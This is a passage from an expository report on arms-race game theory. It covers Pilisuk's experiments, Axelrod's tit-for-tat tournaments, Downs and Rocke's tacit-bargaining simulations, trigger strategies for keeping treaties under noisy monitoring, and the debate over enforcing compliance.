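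Each chip that a player turned to blue cost him one unit of money and gave his partner two. If both turned over all 20, each gained 20. If neither turned over any, neither gained anything. A player who turned over all 20 while his partner turned over none lost 20, and the partner gained 40. The game was therefore a prisoner's dilemma with many intermediate choices. After each game, each player learned exactly what the other had done.

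Pilisuk and colleagues classified the pairs by their last five games. Both players turned over nearly all their chips in 26 pairs (the "Doves") and almost none in 17 (the "Hawks"). The other 21 pairs (the "Mugwumps") were in between. Drawing missiles on the chips made no difference to these totals. A player's attitude to international cooperation did not predict the result either. One active supporter of disarmament repeatedly rearmed at his partner's expense, explaining that the chance to make a killing was too great.

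Early gestures were associated with later cooperation. Of the 14 pairs in which exactly one player turned over more than half of his chips during the first five games, 10 became Doves, compared with 16 of the other 50 pairs. But a gesture had to be answered quickly. Some players in Hawk pairs also made generous moves at the start, but gave up when they got nothing back. In many Dove pairs, each player had an early turn at being generous and a turn at profiting from the other's generosity. One player said afterwards that he had at first thought his partner stupid for letting him win, and only later realised that the partner was inviting him to cooperate.

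These results are weaker evidence that gestures work than they appear, because the players chose whether to make one. People inclined to make a generous move may also be inclined to reciprocate one. The researchers recognised that a proper test would need a confederate who followed a fixed plan.

The experimenters did control one kind of gradualness. Half of the pairs started with 15 "long" games, in which each player reached his decision in 20 moves and could turn over at most two chips per move. The others started with "short" games, in which they decided all at once. Pairs that started with the long games were significantly more likely to become Doves (p < 0.01). This result does not clearly support Osgood, because the partner saw only the final position, not the moves that led to it. The small steps therefore could not have built up the partner's trust and must have affected the player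 taking them, perhaps by giving him more time to think, or by giving someone who began fully armed 20 separate opportunities to disarm.

### Axelrod and tit for tat

Axelrod's evidence came from a tournament between computer programs. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes how he invited game theory experts to submit strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This table shows what a player received in each round, with cooperation labeled "restrains" and defection labeled "arms".

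| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Player restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Player arms | 5 | 1 |

Fourteen programs entered Axelrod's first tournament, and the simplest won. This was tit for tat, which starts with restraint and then copies its rival's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs, whose designers knew what had won the first time but not how long each match would last. Tit for tat won again. It never outscored its opponent in any match, but it won overall because it rewarded cooperation and so many opponents cooperated.

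Axelrod attributed this success to four properties of tit for tat. It never started a conflict, retaliated when provoked, returned to cooperation as soon as its rival did, and was easy to understand. He had expected patience to help and was surprised at how much prompt retaliation mattered. If a player lets several provocations pass, the rival learns that it can gain from them. Under Osgood's rules, by contrast, a government should continue its concessions even without a response and attach no threats to them.

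Axelrod thought that arms control could develop in the same way, without treaties or trust, provided the superpowers expected to keep dealing with each other indefinitely. He added the demanding condition that each side must detect violations before they add up to an advantage too large for retaliation to cancel. Garwin's plan is close to tit for tat, because the United States would begin with restraint and then do whatever the Soviet Union had done.

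### What happens when players make mistakes

Every program in Axelrod's tournaments had accurate information about its opponent's moves, an advantage governments do not have. Suppose two states are both playing tit for tat, and state A arms by mistake in the second round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | restrains | arms (mistake) | restrains | arms | restrains |
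| State B | restrains | restrains | arms | restrains | arms |

B copies the mistake in round 3, A copies B's retaliation in round 4, and they keep taking turns at arming until one of them makes another mistake. That second mistake is as likely to restore peace as to leave both states arming, in which case they both continue until there is a further mistake. The result is the same if A armed only because it misread B's restraint in round 1.

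Let ε be the chance of a mistake in each move, and let r be the long-run chance that a state restrains itself. A state restrains itself either because its rival did so last time and it copies correctly, or because its rival armed and it copies wrongly. So

$$r = (1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r)$$

which gives r = ½ for any ε above zero (and below one). In the long run all four combinations of moves are equally common, so each state averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 instead of 3. Two states that choose their moves by tossing coins would do just as well.

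Rarer mistakes only delay this outcome. If one move in a hundred is a mistake, the states still restrain themselves 68 percent of the time after 50 rounds and 57 percent after 100. This decline is too slow to matter much in practice if rounds are yearly, but it takes about two years if they are weekly. Quick detection therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, because more frequent rounds lead to more accidental quarrels if each round carries the same risk of error.

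Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even very rare errors severely damage tit for tat. The usual remedy is to let some arming go unpunished. A generous version of tit for tat always answers restraint with restraint, and answers arming with restraint with probability q. Molander showed that some unconditional generosity of this kind repairs the damage without inviting exploitation.

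The safe value of q depends on what a rival could gain by cheating once and then returning to restraint. The cheat gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the generous player forgives with probability q, which gives the repentant cheat 3, and otherwise retaliates, which gives it 0. The cheat therefore expects 3q in that round instead of 3, a loss of 3(1 − q). Cheating does not pay if

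$$3(1-q) \geq 2, \quad \text{so} \quad q \leq \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A rival that arms in every round would average 5q + 1(1 − q), which exceeds 3 only when q is above one half. A single act of cheating becomes worthwhile at a lower q, so it sets the limit. Impatience lowers that limit, to about 26 percent if the rival values the next round at nine tenths of the present one.

Forgiveness within this limit is very effective. If one move in a hundred is a mistake and both players forgive a third of the time, they restrain themselves in 97 percent of rounds and average 2.97. Even forgiving one time in ten raises restraint from 50 percent to about 92 percent, because each act of forgiveness can end a feud that might otherwise last dozens of rounds.

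Other evidence supports this. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a new computer tournament with random errors. Tit for tat did poorly, while strategies that were more generous than their opponents did well. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992) simulated a population of strategies in which the more successful ones became more common. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, recounts that a more generous strategy eventually replaced tit for tat once there were random errors. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, however, generosity succeeded only after harsher strategies had removed the exploiters. Two governments in an arms race have no surrounding population to do this.

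People respond to errors much as the programs did. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that errors reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played strict tit for tat, and that a more generous partner could overcome this effect.

The limit of one third ensures only that a rival with these payoffs cannot do better by cheating. A rival that arms regardless, as a deadlock state would, takes advantage of every act of forgiveness. Against such a rival, a player that forgives a third of the time averages 0.67 per round, while strict tit for tat earns 1 in every round after the first. The limit is also sensitive to the rival's payoffs. If arming alone is worth 5.5 to the rival instead of 5, the limit falls to one sixth, and if it is worth 6, no forgiveness is safe. What a rival gains from arming is private information,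 so a government that wants to be generous has to guess how often it can safely forgive.

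## Downs and Rocke on starting mutual restraint

Downs and Rocke tried to work out what a government should do when it has to guess how its rival will respond. Their answer depends on how likely the rival is to reciprocate and how badly each side misreads the other.

### Three ways to slow a race

Downs and colleagues compared three routes to mutual restraint. A state can take a unilateral step, such as building defences, without waiting for its rival to respond. It can bargain tacitly, making its next step depend on the rival's, or it can negotiate terms before either side moves. The payoff tables at the start of this report suggest where each is most useful.

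Unilateral action is most likely to work between stag-hunt states, because a change in what such a state expects of its rival can change its own choice. The British foreign minister Lord Palmerston hoped for such an effect after the London Conference on Belgium. In a letter quoted in the 1985 article, he wrote that France should see proof of the other powers' peaceful intentions in their decision to give up the Belgian fortresses as points of attack.

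A state with prisoner's-dilemma preferences would welcome such a step and keep arming. It holds back only if it expects that arming would end the other side's restraint, and tacit bargaining is meant to create that expectation. Negotiation can settle details that are hard to convey through actions, such as what counts as a breach, but the two states still have to uphold the result through tacit bargaining.

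Deadlock is the hardest case because a deadlock state gains nothing from restraint alone. Negotiators can sometimes make restraint worthwhile by adding something else to the deal, such as a trade concession. Domestic changes can also alter a state's preferences. Oye describes the 1985 article as a study of how domestic structure shapes payoffs. A state that races because its admirals or arms manufacturers profit may stop when they lose influence.

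Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, lists the article among works that treat the choice of arms levels as a problem like the prisoner's dilemma. That description is too narrow, since the article also deals with the stag hunt.

Even a purely defensive step may not slow the race. Downs and colleagues consider a state whose defences make each of its rival's weapons 10 percent less effective. The rival now needs about 10 percent more weapons, and must pay about 10 percent more, for the same striking power. The higher price will probably make it want less striking power. If it wants 10 percent less, it buys about as many weapons as before. It buys more weapons if the reduction is smaller than that, and fewer if it is larger. To predict the effect, the state that builds the defences would need to know how much its rival values striking power, which is usually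 private information.

### Where a gesture can go wrong

The article's four sources of uncertainty affect a gesture at different points. Problems of control arise first, because a government may order a cut that its armed services do not carry out. The article cites Graham Allison's account, in which President Kennedy had wanted the American missiles in Turkey removed but they were still there during the Cuban missile crisis. It notes that later research challenges this account.

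Even if the cut takes place, the rival may miss it because its intelligence is imperfect, or see it and misinterpret it. Both the 1985 and 1987 articles cite *Enemies in Politics*, in which Ole Holsti found that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, tended to attribute friendlier Soviet behaviour to weakness. A leader who thinks this way will see a concession as a reason to keep up the pressure. The rival may also misrepresent its aims by answering the gesture insincerely, in the hope of a larger one.

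### The 1987 simulation

*Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* uses a computer simulation to study these difficulties. State A does not know which of three strategies its rival, state B, is following, and each state sees the other's arms imperfectly. Downs and Rocke tested seven strategies for A against each of B's three.

A state's net benefit in each turn depends on both sides' new levels of arms and on how much the state has changed its own level since the previous turn. The cost of an increase is quadratic, so it grows faster than the increase. Downs and Rocke chose this form because industry and the political system struggle with very large expansions. A separate formula covers cuts. Four constants, a, b, c and d, set the size of the benefits and costs. In every case b and c are 1 and d is 0.5, while a is 6 in the base case and 3 in a "low-benefit" case.

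With these payoffs, one size of increase is best for A in any turn, whatever B does. The simulation begins with both states building at this individually best rate, as if they had been doing so for some time. Neither side would gain by going faster, so a failed gesture cannot make the race much worse. Downs and Rocke thought that starting from a slower race would have strengthened their conclusions. They allowed A to exceed the best rate because a strategy based on punishment may require it.

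A simpler payoff with the same main features makes it possible to follow a gesture by hand. The numbers from here on are illustrative and are not Downs and Rocke's results. Let x be what a state builds in a round and y what its rival builds, and count the whole lifetime value of a weapon in the round in which the state builds it:

$$\text{payoff} = 2(x-y) - \frac{x^2}{10}$$

Each unit of advantage is worth 2, and building costs rise with the square of x. A state does best by building 10 whatever y is, because at that rate one more unit costs as much as it is worth. If both states build 10, neither gains on the other and each gets −10. If both build 4, each gets −1.6. A state that builds 4 while its rival builds 10 gets −13.6, and the rival gets 2. The choice between 4 and 10 is therefore a prisoner's dilemma.

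### Three kinds of rival

In Downs and Rocke's simulation, a reciprocal rival builds as much as A built in the previous turn. A deadlock rival repeats its own last increase whatever A does.

The third strategy, cautious reciprocity, means answering a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. B compares A's last increase with B's own increase one turn earlier. If A were copying B, the two would be equal, so a smaller increase by A is a new cooperative gesture. B then builds an amount midway between the two. If A's increase is equal or larger, B copies it but stays below the individually best rate.

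Suppose that A makes a gesture of 6 by cutting its building from 10 to 4 in round 1, and keeps to 4.

| Amount built in round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reciprocal rival | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cautious rival | 10 | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 4.4 |
| Deadlock rival | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The cautious rival closes half of the remaining gap in each round, so it ends up almost as restrained as the reciprocal one. But A has to be patient. If A starts copying a cautious rival in round 3, it builds 7 in that round while the rival builds 5.5. They swap levels in round 4 and in every round after that. Each side then builds 6.25 on average, so by copying too early A permanently forfeits more than a third of the reduction it offered.

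Impatience does even more harm when the rival reciprocates. If A builds 4 only once and then copies its rival's previous move, the two states keep swapping places, one building 4 while the other builds 10, as two tit-for-tat players do after a single mistake.

Cautious reciprocity also benefits B at first. In round 2, B gets 1.1 by building 7, whereas matching A's 4 would have brought −1.6. A cannot tell from the 7 whether B is nervous or is taking what it can while keeping A interested in restraint, because either motive would lead B to build 7.

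### How large the gesture should be

Downs and Rocke measured the value of a gesture by comparing A's payoff with and without it. If P₀ is the payoff with no gesture and P_G the payoff with a gesture of size G, they plotted

$$\frac{P_G - P_0}{P_0}$$

against G, estimating the payoffs by simulation. They also ran separate simulations for a deadlock rival and a reciprocal one, since the same gesture is a loss against one and may be an investment against the other.

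In the simpler model, a state that builds 10 − G instead of 10 gives up 2G in relative strength and saves 2G − G²/10 in building costs. If the rival does not respond, the state loses G²/10 in each round. If the rival makes an equal cut, the state recovers the 2G in relative strength and gains 2G − G²/10. A state that intends to hold its gesture for a long time, and so can ignore the first round, gains on average if it thinks the chance of a matching cut is above G/20.

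| Size of gesture | Loss per round if the rival ignores it | Gain per round if the rival matches it | Chance of a match needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 10% |
| 6 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 30% |
| 10 (stops building) | 10 | 10 | 50% |

A state that is building at its best rate loses very little by making a small gesture, because it gains almost nothing from the last few weapons. A gesture of 2 gives up a fifth of the build-up, but the state loses only a twenty-fifth as much as it would by stopping altogether. But the benefit of a matching cut is nearly proportional to its size when the gesture is small. A government can therefore justify a small slowdown even if it is fairly sure that its rival will ignore it. Garwin's proposal lies beyond the bottom of the table because it would have taken existing forces out of service, not just slowed new building.

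This result depends on each side building weapons at the rate it prefers. If a state already builds less than it would like, perhaps because its legislature has cut the budget, any weapons it gives up are worth clearly more than they cost, so even a small gesture is a real sacrifice.

Lower benefits make the race less intense but give governments less to gain from ending it. If a unit of advantage is worth 1 instead of 2 in the simpler model, the best rate falls from 10 to 5 and the cost of the race falls from 10 per round to 2.5. By this reasoning, a milder race is no easier to slow, because the chance of a match needed to break even on a given percentage cut stays the same. For a 40 percent cut in the build-up, it is 20 percent in both cases.

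### Matching the strategy to the belief

A real government has to choose a strategy without knowing which strategy its rival is following. Downs and Rocke represented A's beliefs about B as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty that B is following one of the three strategies, and the centre stands for a one-in-three chance of each. They simulated how each of A's seven strategies performed against each of B's three, then weighted the payoffs by the probabilities at each point. This divided the triangle into regions according to which of A's strategies was best. They repeated the calculation for each environment.

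The simpler model can show how such regions arise. Suppose the race lasts ten rounds, A sees B's building accurately, and A considers only three strategies. A can make no gesture. It can start small, building 8 for two rounds, then 4 if B has cut its own building or 10 if B has not. Or it can start large, building 4 immediately and returning to 10 after two rounds if B has not responded. The table shows A's total gain compared with making no gesture.

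| A's strategy | Reciprocal rival | Cautious rival | Deadlock rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gesture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small start | 62.4 | 50.5 | −0.8 |
| Large start | 72 | 60 | −7.2 |

For example, a large start against a reciprocal rival loses 3.6 in the first round and gains 8.4 in each of the other nine, for a net gain of 72.

If A thinks a reciprocal rival and a cautious one are equally likely, a large start is best when the chance of deadlock is below about 60 percent. A small start is best from there up to almost 99 percent, and doing nothing is best above that. Osgood's advice to begin with small steps therefore suits a pessimistic government, but an optimistic one loses time by following it.

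These figures are too favourable to gestures because both opening strategies depend on A seeing accurately what B has done, which states in an arms race cannot do. The strategies limit A's losses by stopping after two rounds without a response. If A instead held a large gesture against a deadlock rival for all ten rounds, it would lose 36 rather than 7.2.

### Error and bias

Suppose A's estimates of B's building contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2 units. In round 2, a cautious rival cuts its building from 10 to 9 after a small start, or to 7 after a large one. If A decides whether B has responded by checking whether its estimate is closer to 10 or to the reduced level, it will be wrong about 40 percent of the time after the small start and about 23 percent after the large one. B has the same difficulty detecting A's initial gesture. Random error is therefore a reason to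 make a larger gesture, despite the risk of facing a deadlock rival, which favours a smaller one.

Waiting helps with random error, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. If the errors in different rounds are independent, the average of four rounds has half the error of a single round. But A continues to lose ground to a deadlock rival while it waits.

Downs and Rocke gave their states random error and also a bias, which does not cancel out. They drew on psychological research to support the bias. One study they cite, by Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly, found that people remember their own contributions to shared work more readily than other people's. Governments that do the same will give themselves full credit for holding back and their rivals only partial credit. In a note to *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke wrote that a larger bias than theirs makes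 tacit bargaining "almost impossible", and that a smaller one would be "historically naive".

The simpler model illustrates the first of these claims. Suppose that B sees 2 units more than A really builds. If A makes a small start by building 8, B sees 10 and notices no gesture. If A makes a large start by building 4, B sees 6 and can recognise the gesture, but a reciprocal B will build 6 in reply. If the bias rises to 6 units, B sees 10 even when A builds 4, so it misses the large start as well. Bias therefore hides smaller gestures first. A government that wants its rival to notice is left with very large gestures, which it should make only if it is already fairly confident of a response.

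Bias also undoes restraint after both sides have achieved it. If two reciprocal states each build 4 units, and each overestimates the other's building by 1, both build 5 in the next round, then 6, and are back at 10 after six rounds. With a bias of 3, this takes two rounds. Neither state has cheated, and each believes it has only matched the other. If nothing stops them at 10, they keep building more each round and end up in a faster race than either would have chosen alone.

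A state could correct for this by building less than it sees. If both states have a bias of 1 and build 80 percent of what they observe, they can stay at 4 indefinitely, because 80 percent of 5 is 4. Against a deadlock rival that builds 10, such a state would see 11 and build 8.8, losing only about 0.14 per round. Modest, deliberate generosity would therefore remedy the problem with little loss. But a government that knew it was biased would already be discounting its estimates, and one that trusted them would have to tell its legislature that it was knowingly falling behind.

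Downs and Rocke chose the level of bias in their 1987 simulation by judgement, and the results depend heavily on it. They picked a value between one that would have ruled out tacit bargaining almost entirely and one they considered unrealistic, and did not offer it as a measurement of how far any particular pair of governments misread each other. The simulation can support the claim that some gestures are worthwhile at a moderate bias, but whether real governments' bias is that moderate is a historical question.

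### What the simulation assumes

B's strategies are fixed rules, so B never considers how to exploit A's. This leaves out strategic misrepresentation, the first source of uncertainty on the 1985 list. In the simpler model, a hostile B could answer A's small start by building 8 in round 2, which would lower its own payoff by 0.4. A would conclude that B was cooperative and cut to 4 in round 3, while B went back to 10 and gained 12 from A's cut. Kydd's model of trust deals with this problem by letting each type of state choose its best plan. In that model, B's answer to a small gesture does not show that B is cooperative if a hostile B would lose little by giving the same answer.

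The simulation also restricts A's motives. A's best increase in a single turn is the same whatever B does, so A cannot be a stag-hunt state, which wants to arm only if its rival arms. The simulation therefore excludes races in which both governments would gladly stop if they felt safe. Gestures should be more effective in such races, at least when the rival can see them, because a reassured stag-hunt state has no temptation to exploit them. By leaving these races out, Downs and Rocke may have made tacit bargaining look harder than it sometimes is.

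Another limitation is that Downs and Rocke changed their three parameters only one at a time from the base case, explaining that readers would struggle to take in eight charts at once. This design can miss effects that appear only when two parameters change together. For example, a race with low benefits involves smaller build-ups and therefore smaller gestures. These are harder to see if observation errors stay the same size, and hardest to see when those errors are also large.

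Most importantly, a government can use the triangle to choose an action given its beliefs, but not to form those beliefs. Two officials could accept every calculation and still disagree about whether to make a gesture, because one puts the chance of deadlock at 50 percent and the other at 99 percent. In the simpler model, the first should recommend a large start and the second should recommend nothing. They could still agree on a small start, which would do little harm if the second official turned out to be right. It would also give both of them some evidence, provided that the rival could see the gesture and had no reason to fake a response.

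### From starting restraint to keeping it

Downs and Rocke (1990) returned to these questions in their book, which covers attempts to slow or halt arms races and ways to maintain agreements. In describing the book, the University of Michigan Press presents tacit bargaining as an overlooked alternative to war and negotiation, and calls it "especially germane to the problem of treaty maintenance".

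The simulation helps explain the change of emphasis. Before any agreement exists, a government has to risk a gesture without knowing whether its rival wants restraint, and a small gesture may go unnoticed because of errors and biases. A treaty removes part of this difficulty by setting a limit. Neither side has to infer an offer from a slightly lower rate of building, and each can compare what it sees with an agreed figure. Each side may still be tempted to exceed the limit, and an honest rival may still appear to have done so.

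## Downs and Rocke on keeping an agreement when cheating is hard to see

Because no court enforces arms treaties, Downs and Rocke's 1990 book treated keeping one as a continuing tacit bargain. Whether a state respects the limit depends partly on how it expects its rival to respond to signs of possible cheating. A government that never responds lets its rival cheat safely, but one that responds to every high estimate of its rival's weapons will soon be in an arms race with a state that has kept the agreement.

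### A model from the study of cartels

Downs and Rocke took their approach to this problem from the economics of cartels. Firms in a cartel agree to limit their sales to keep the price high, but each could earn more by secretly selling extra. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that can see the market price but not each other's sales. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated, or only that customers bought less than usual.

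In Green and Porter's model, the firms follow a trigger strategy. They keep to their quotas as long as the price stays above a certain level. If it falls below that level, they all sell freely for a fixed number of periods and then return to their quotas. When the strategy works, no firm cheats, and every firm can work this out, so they know that a price collapse is the result of weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they did not respond to low prices.

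In the arms control version, an estimate of the rival's arsenal replaces the price. Each state keeps to the limit until an estimate passes a threshold, and then both arm, either for a set time or permanently.

### When compliance pays

Let g be what a state gains by cheating for one round. Let q be the chance that it sets off the alarm when it complies, and p the chance when it cheats. The cost of the punishment, C, is the difference between what the state could expect if the agreement continued and what it can expect once the punishment starts. With the discount factor δ from the first section, the state complies if

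$$g \leq \delta\,(p-q)\,C$$

For an agreement to hold, a state's gain from cheating must not exceed the cost of punishment times the discounted increase in the chance of punishment that cheating brings. Only the increase counts, because a state that may be punished even when it is honest has less to lose by cheating.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) use the same condition for violations that are always visible. The punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation helped it. It does not have to equal the harm to the victim or take the same form as the offence. A response that copies the violation, as tit for tat would, may be fair but too weak to deter, or harsher than necessary.

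Here is an example with illustrative numbers. A treaty limits each side to 100 weapons. The only practical way to cheat is to add a squadron of ten, and the watching state sounds the alarm if its estimate is above 108. Its estimates are right on average, with errors that follow a normal distribution. As in the first section, mutual restraint is worth 3 per round and mutual arming 2, and δ is 0.9. An agreement that is never interrupted is then worth 10 more than a race. If an alarm ends the agreement for good, its value is

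$$V = \frac{1}{1-\delta(1-q)}$$

and C equals V, because the punishment takes away everything the agreement still had to offer.

| Standard error of the estimates | False alarms per round | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of the agreement | Largest temptation deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 10 | 9.0 |
| 5 weapons | 5.5% | 65.5% | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 10 weapons | 21% | 58% | 3.4 | 1.1 |

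Doubling the error from 5 to 10 lowers the chance of catching a cheat by less than eight percentage points, yet it cuts the largest temptation the treaty can withstand by more than two thirds. Most of that drop comes from the increase in false alarms. If the detection rate had fallen to 58 percent and false alarms had stayed at 5.5 percent, the treaty could still have deterred a temptation of 3.2. When false alarms are frequent, complying protects a state less from punishment. The agreement is also less valuable, so a state has less reason to fear losing it.

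The table assumes that only one side's compliance is in doubt. If two states both comply and monitor each other with independent errors, at least one of them wrongly detects cheating in 11 percent of rounds with the smaller error and 38 percent with the larger.

### How long to punish, and when

Ending an agreement for good is more than a small temptation calls for. If both sides arm for T rounds and then return to the treaty, the agreement is worth

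$$V = \frac{1}{1-\delta+\delta q\,(1-\delta^{T})}$$

and the cost of a punishment is (1 − δᵀ)V. In the prisoner's dilemma of the first section, a state that arms alone gets 4 instead of 3, a temptation of 1. The shortest punishment that deters it depends heavily on the quality of the estimates.

| | Standard error of 5 | Standard error of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of punishment needed | 3 | 12 |
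| Share of rounds that honest states spend punishing | 14% | 72% |
| Value of the agreement, out of 10 | 8.8 | 4.2 |

With the larger error, two states that never cheat are in an arms race nearly three quarters of the time. They are still better off than they would be without a treaty, though an outside observer might find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

The states can also change the level that triggers the alarm. Lowering it catches more cheats, but with an error of 5 and an alarm at 105, honest states set off the alarm in 16 percent of rounds, and the largest temptation that a permanent punishment can deter falls from 3.6 to 2.5. Raising it may make the agreement more valuable, even though it catches fewer cheats. With an error of 10 and an alarm at 120, the watching state catches a cheat only 16 percent of the time, and deterring a temptation of 1 takes a virtually permanent punishment.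 But honest states set off this alarm only about once in 44 rounds, and the agreement is worth 8.3, about twice as much as with the alarm at 108 and twelve rounds of punishment.

The higher alarm does better because very high estimates are stronger evidence of cheating. A cheating state is seven times as likely as an honest one to produce an estimate above 120, but less than three times as likely to produce one above 108. Economists who extended Green and Porter's work found that this holds quite generally. In a 1992 passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), David Pearce explains that combining a wider range of triggers with a milder punishment usually wastes value because of its "poorer ability to discriminate between good and bad behavior".

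Under the rare and severe punishment, one bad estimate would force two states that had both kept the treaty to race forever. They would have every reason to sign a new treaty the following year, and if both expect to do that, the threat no longer deters cheating. Governments would find a three-year suspension more credible.

Small violations are harder to deter. Suppose a state can add weapons one at a time, each worth 0.1, a tenth of the squadron's value. With an error of 5 and the alarm at 108, one extra weapon raises the chance of an alarm from 5.5 to 8.1 percent. Under a three-round punishment, the added risk gives the cheat an expected loss of only about 0.06, less than the 0.1 it gains. A rule that deters a state from adding ten weapons therefore still leaves it better off adding one. The punishment would have to last eight rounds to deter the single weapon as well.

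### Punishing a rival that is probably innocent

If a trigger strategy deters all cheating, every alarm is false. Officials would then have to defend a costly response to a violation that, by their own reasoning, probably did not happen. The political scientist Barry O'Neill found a milder form of this problem in a model where some states do cheat. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991), one state decides whether to violate a treaty. An observer sees an indicator that reads "guilty" or "innocent" and decides whether to accuse, without knowing how much the other state would gain from cheating undetected.

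O'Neill compared two indicators of cheating. The first gives a "guilty" reading for 30 percent of states that cheat and 20 percent of honest states, and the second does so for 76 percent of states that cheat and 10 percent of honest states.

| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the inspected state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it has cheated, given a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |

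The better indicator leaves the observer less certain after a "guilty" reading, because few states dare to cheat against it and a larger share of the "guilty" readings therefore come from innocent states. The observer is still better off, because there is much less cheating. In 1981 Eugene Rostow, the head of the American arms control agency, called for verification that would keep ambiguous situations to a minimum. O'Neill argues that this was the wrong standard, because doubt about a particular piece of evidence can result from successful deterrence.

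O'Neill's observer accuses after only 62 percent of the improved indicator's "guilty" readings, so deterrence does not require a response every time, only often enough for a potential cheat to take the risk seriously. Governments have sometimes failed to respond that often. The Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923, let the United States convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the finished ships were closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics kept it from responding to some that it knew about or suspected. They also cite Fred Iklé's 1961 article "After Detection—What?", on the difficulty of responding to a violation once it is found. Better monitoring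 would have helped the United States detect more violations, but it would not have removed the domestic political obstacles to responding.

### Breaches that no threat can prevent

The states in these examples break a treaty only when they gain from it, and a heavy enough punishment removes the gain. Real governments also face pressure at home that they cannot predict when they sign. Downs and Rocke (1995), in *Optimal Imperfection?*, examined how this affects the design of international institutions. Their main case was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, whose weak enforcement many people regarded as a defect. A government that has promised low tariffs may find a few years later that it will fall from power unless it protects an important industry. Downs and Rocke argued that weak enforcement can be a sensible precaution when every member knows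 it may one day be in that position.

The arms example shows why. Suppose monitoring is perfect, but in one round out of ten, pressure at home makes a breach worth 12 to one of the governments. Nothing can deter that breach, since even losing the agreement permanently would lower a state's payoff by no more than 9. In the other rounds the temptation is 1, as before. The values here exclude each side's gains and losses from the unavoidable breaches themselves.

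| Response to a breach | Is ordinary cheating deterred? | Value of the agreement, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 |
| Race for one round | No | 0 |
| Race for two rounds | Yes | 8.5 |
| Race for ever | Yes | 5.3 |

In this example, two rounds of punishment are enough to keep governments compliant in normal times. Longer punishment adds no useful deterrence and does more harm to both sides after each unavoidable breach. The best treaty therefore limits punishment to two rounds and accepts that members will sometimes break the agreement.

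This result is consistent with the finding that rare, severe punishments work best, because the two concern different problems. If false alarms come from errors of measurement, the states can avoid most of them by responding only to a very high estimate, and the response can then be severe. Raising the threshold does not help in the same way against domestic pressure, because a government under pressure really has exceeded the limit, perhaps by a lot. The other state cannot tell from the size of the breach whether the government was greedy or desperate. It may be able to tell if it knows its rival's politics well, but a rival that wants to cheat has a reason to exaggerate its troubles at home.

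Some states may want to comply but lack the means. Downs and Rocke considered this problem in a chapter on institutions such as the European Union and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Doubts about a state's capacity to comply affect whether the others admit it. In arms control, the closest parallel is a government whose armed services ignore its orders. Punishing such a government deters violations only if it gives the leaders a reason to take control of those services.

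### Why ambitious treaties need more enforcement

Mild punishment is not enough for every agreement, because some create much larger temptations to cheat than others. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom illustrated this with two states that would each charge a tariff of 100 percent without a treaty. Violations are visible, and the next round counts for 95 percent as much as the present one. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a punishment of two rounds. Deeper cuts increase the gain from cheating faster than the gain from cooperating, so they need longer punishments. Even a permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

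They were arguing against a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties even though enforcement is weak or absent. On this "managerial" view, most breaches result from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and the remedy is consultation and technical help. The Chayeses also warned that retaliation could set off a long cycle of reprisals, as it does between tit-for-tat players who make mistakes.

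Downs and colleagues replied that good compliance may only mean that states avoid difficult promises. They compared this to a school orchestra that gives up most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. The first arms agreements between the superpowers fit this explanation. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons froze the number of American land-based launchers when the United States was not building any more of them. Its successor, SALT II, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Because these limits were so close to each side's own plans, neither side needed much of a threat to keep to them.

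Their explanation works less well for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which abolished a whole class of weapons, or for the later cuts in strategic and conventional forces. These agreements required large changes and made no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues concede that there is "no easy answer", and suggest that the cuts look deep only by comparison with what the old Soviet system would have built. That is reasonable for the agreements of the 1990s, but the missile treaty dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet leaders' preferences had already changed by then, and such a change can make possible agreements that a trigger strategy could not sustain.

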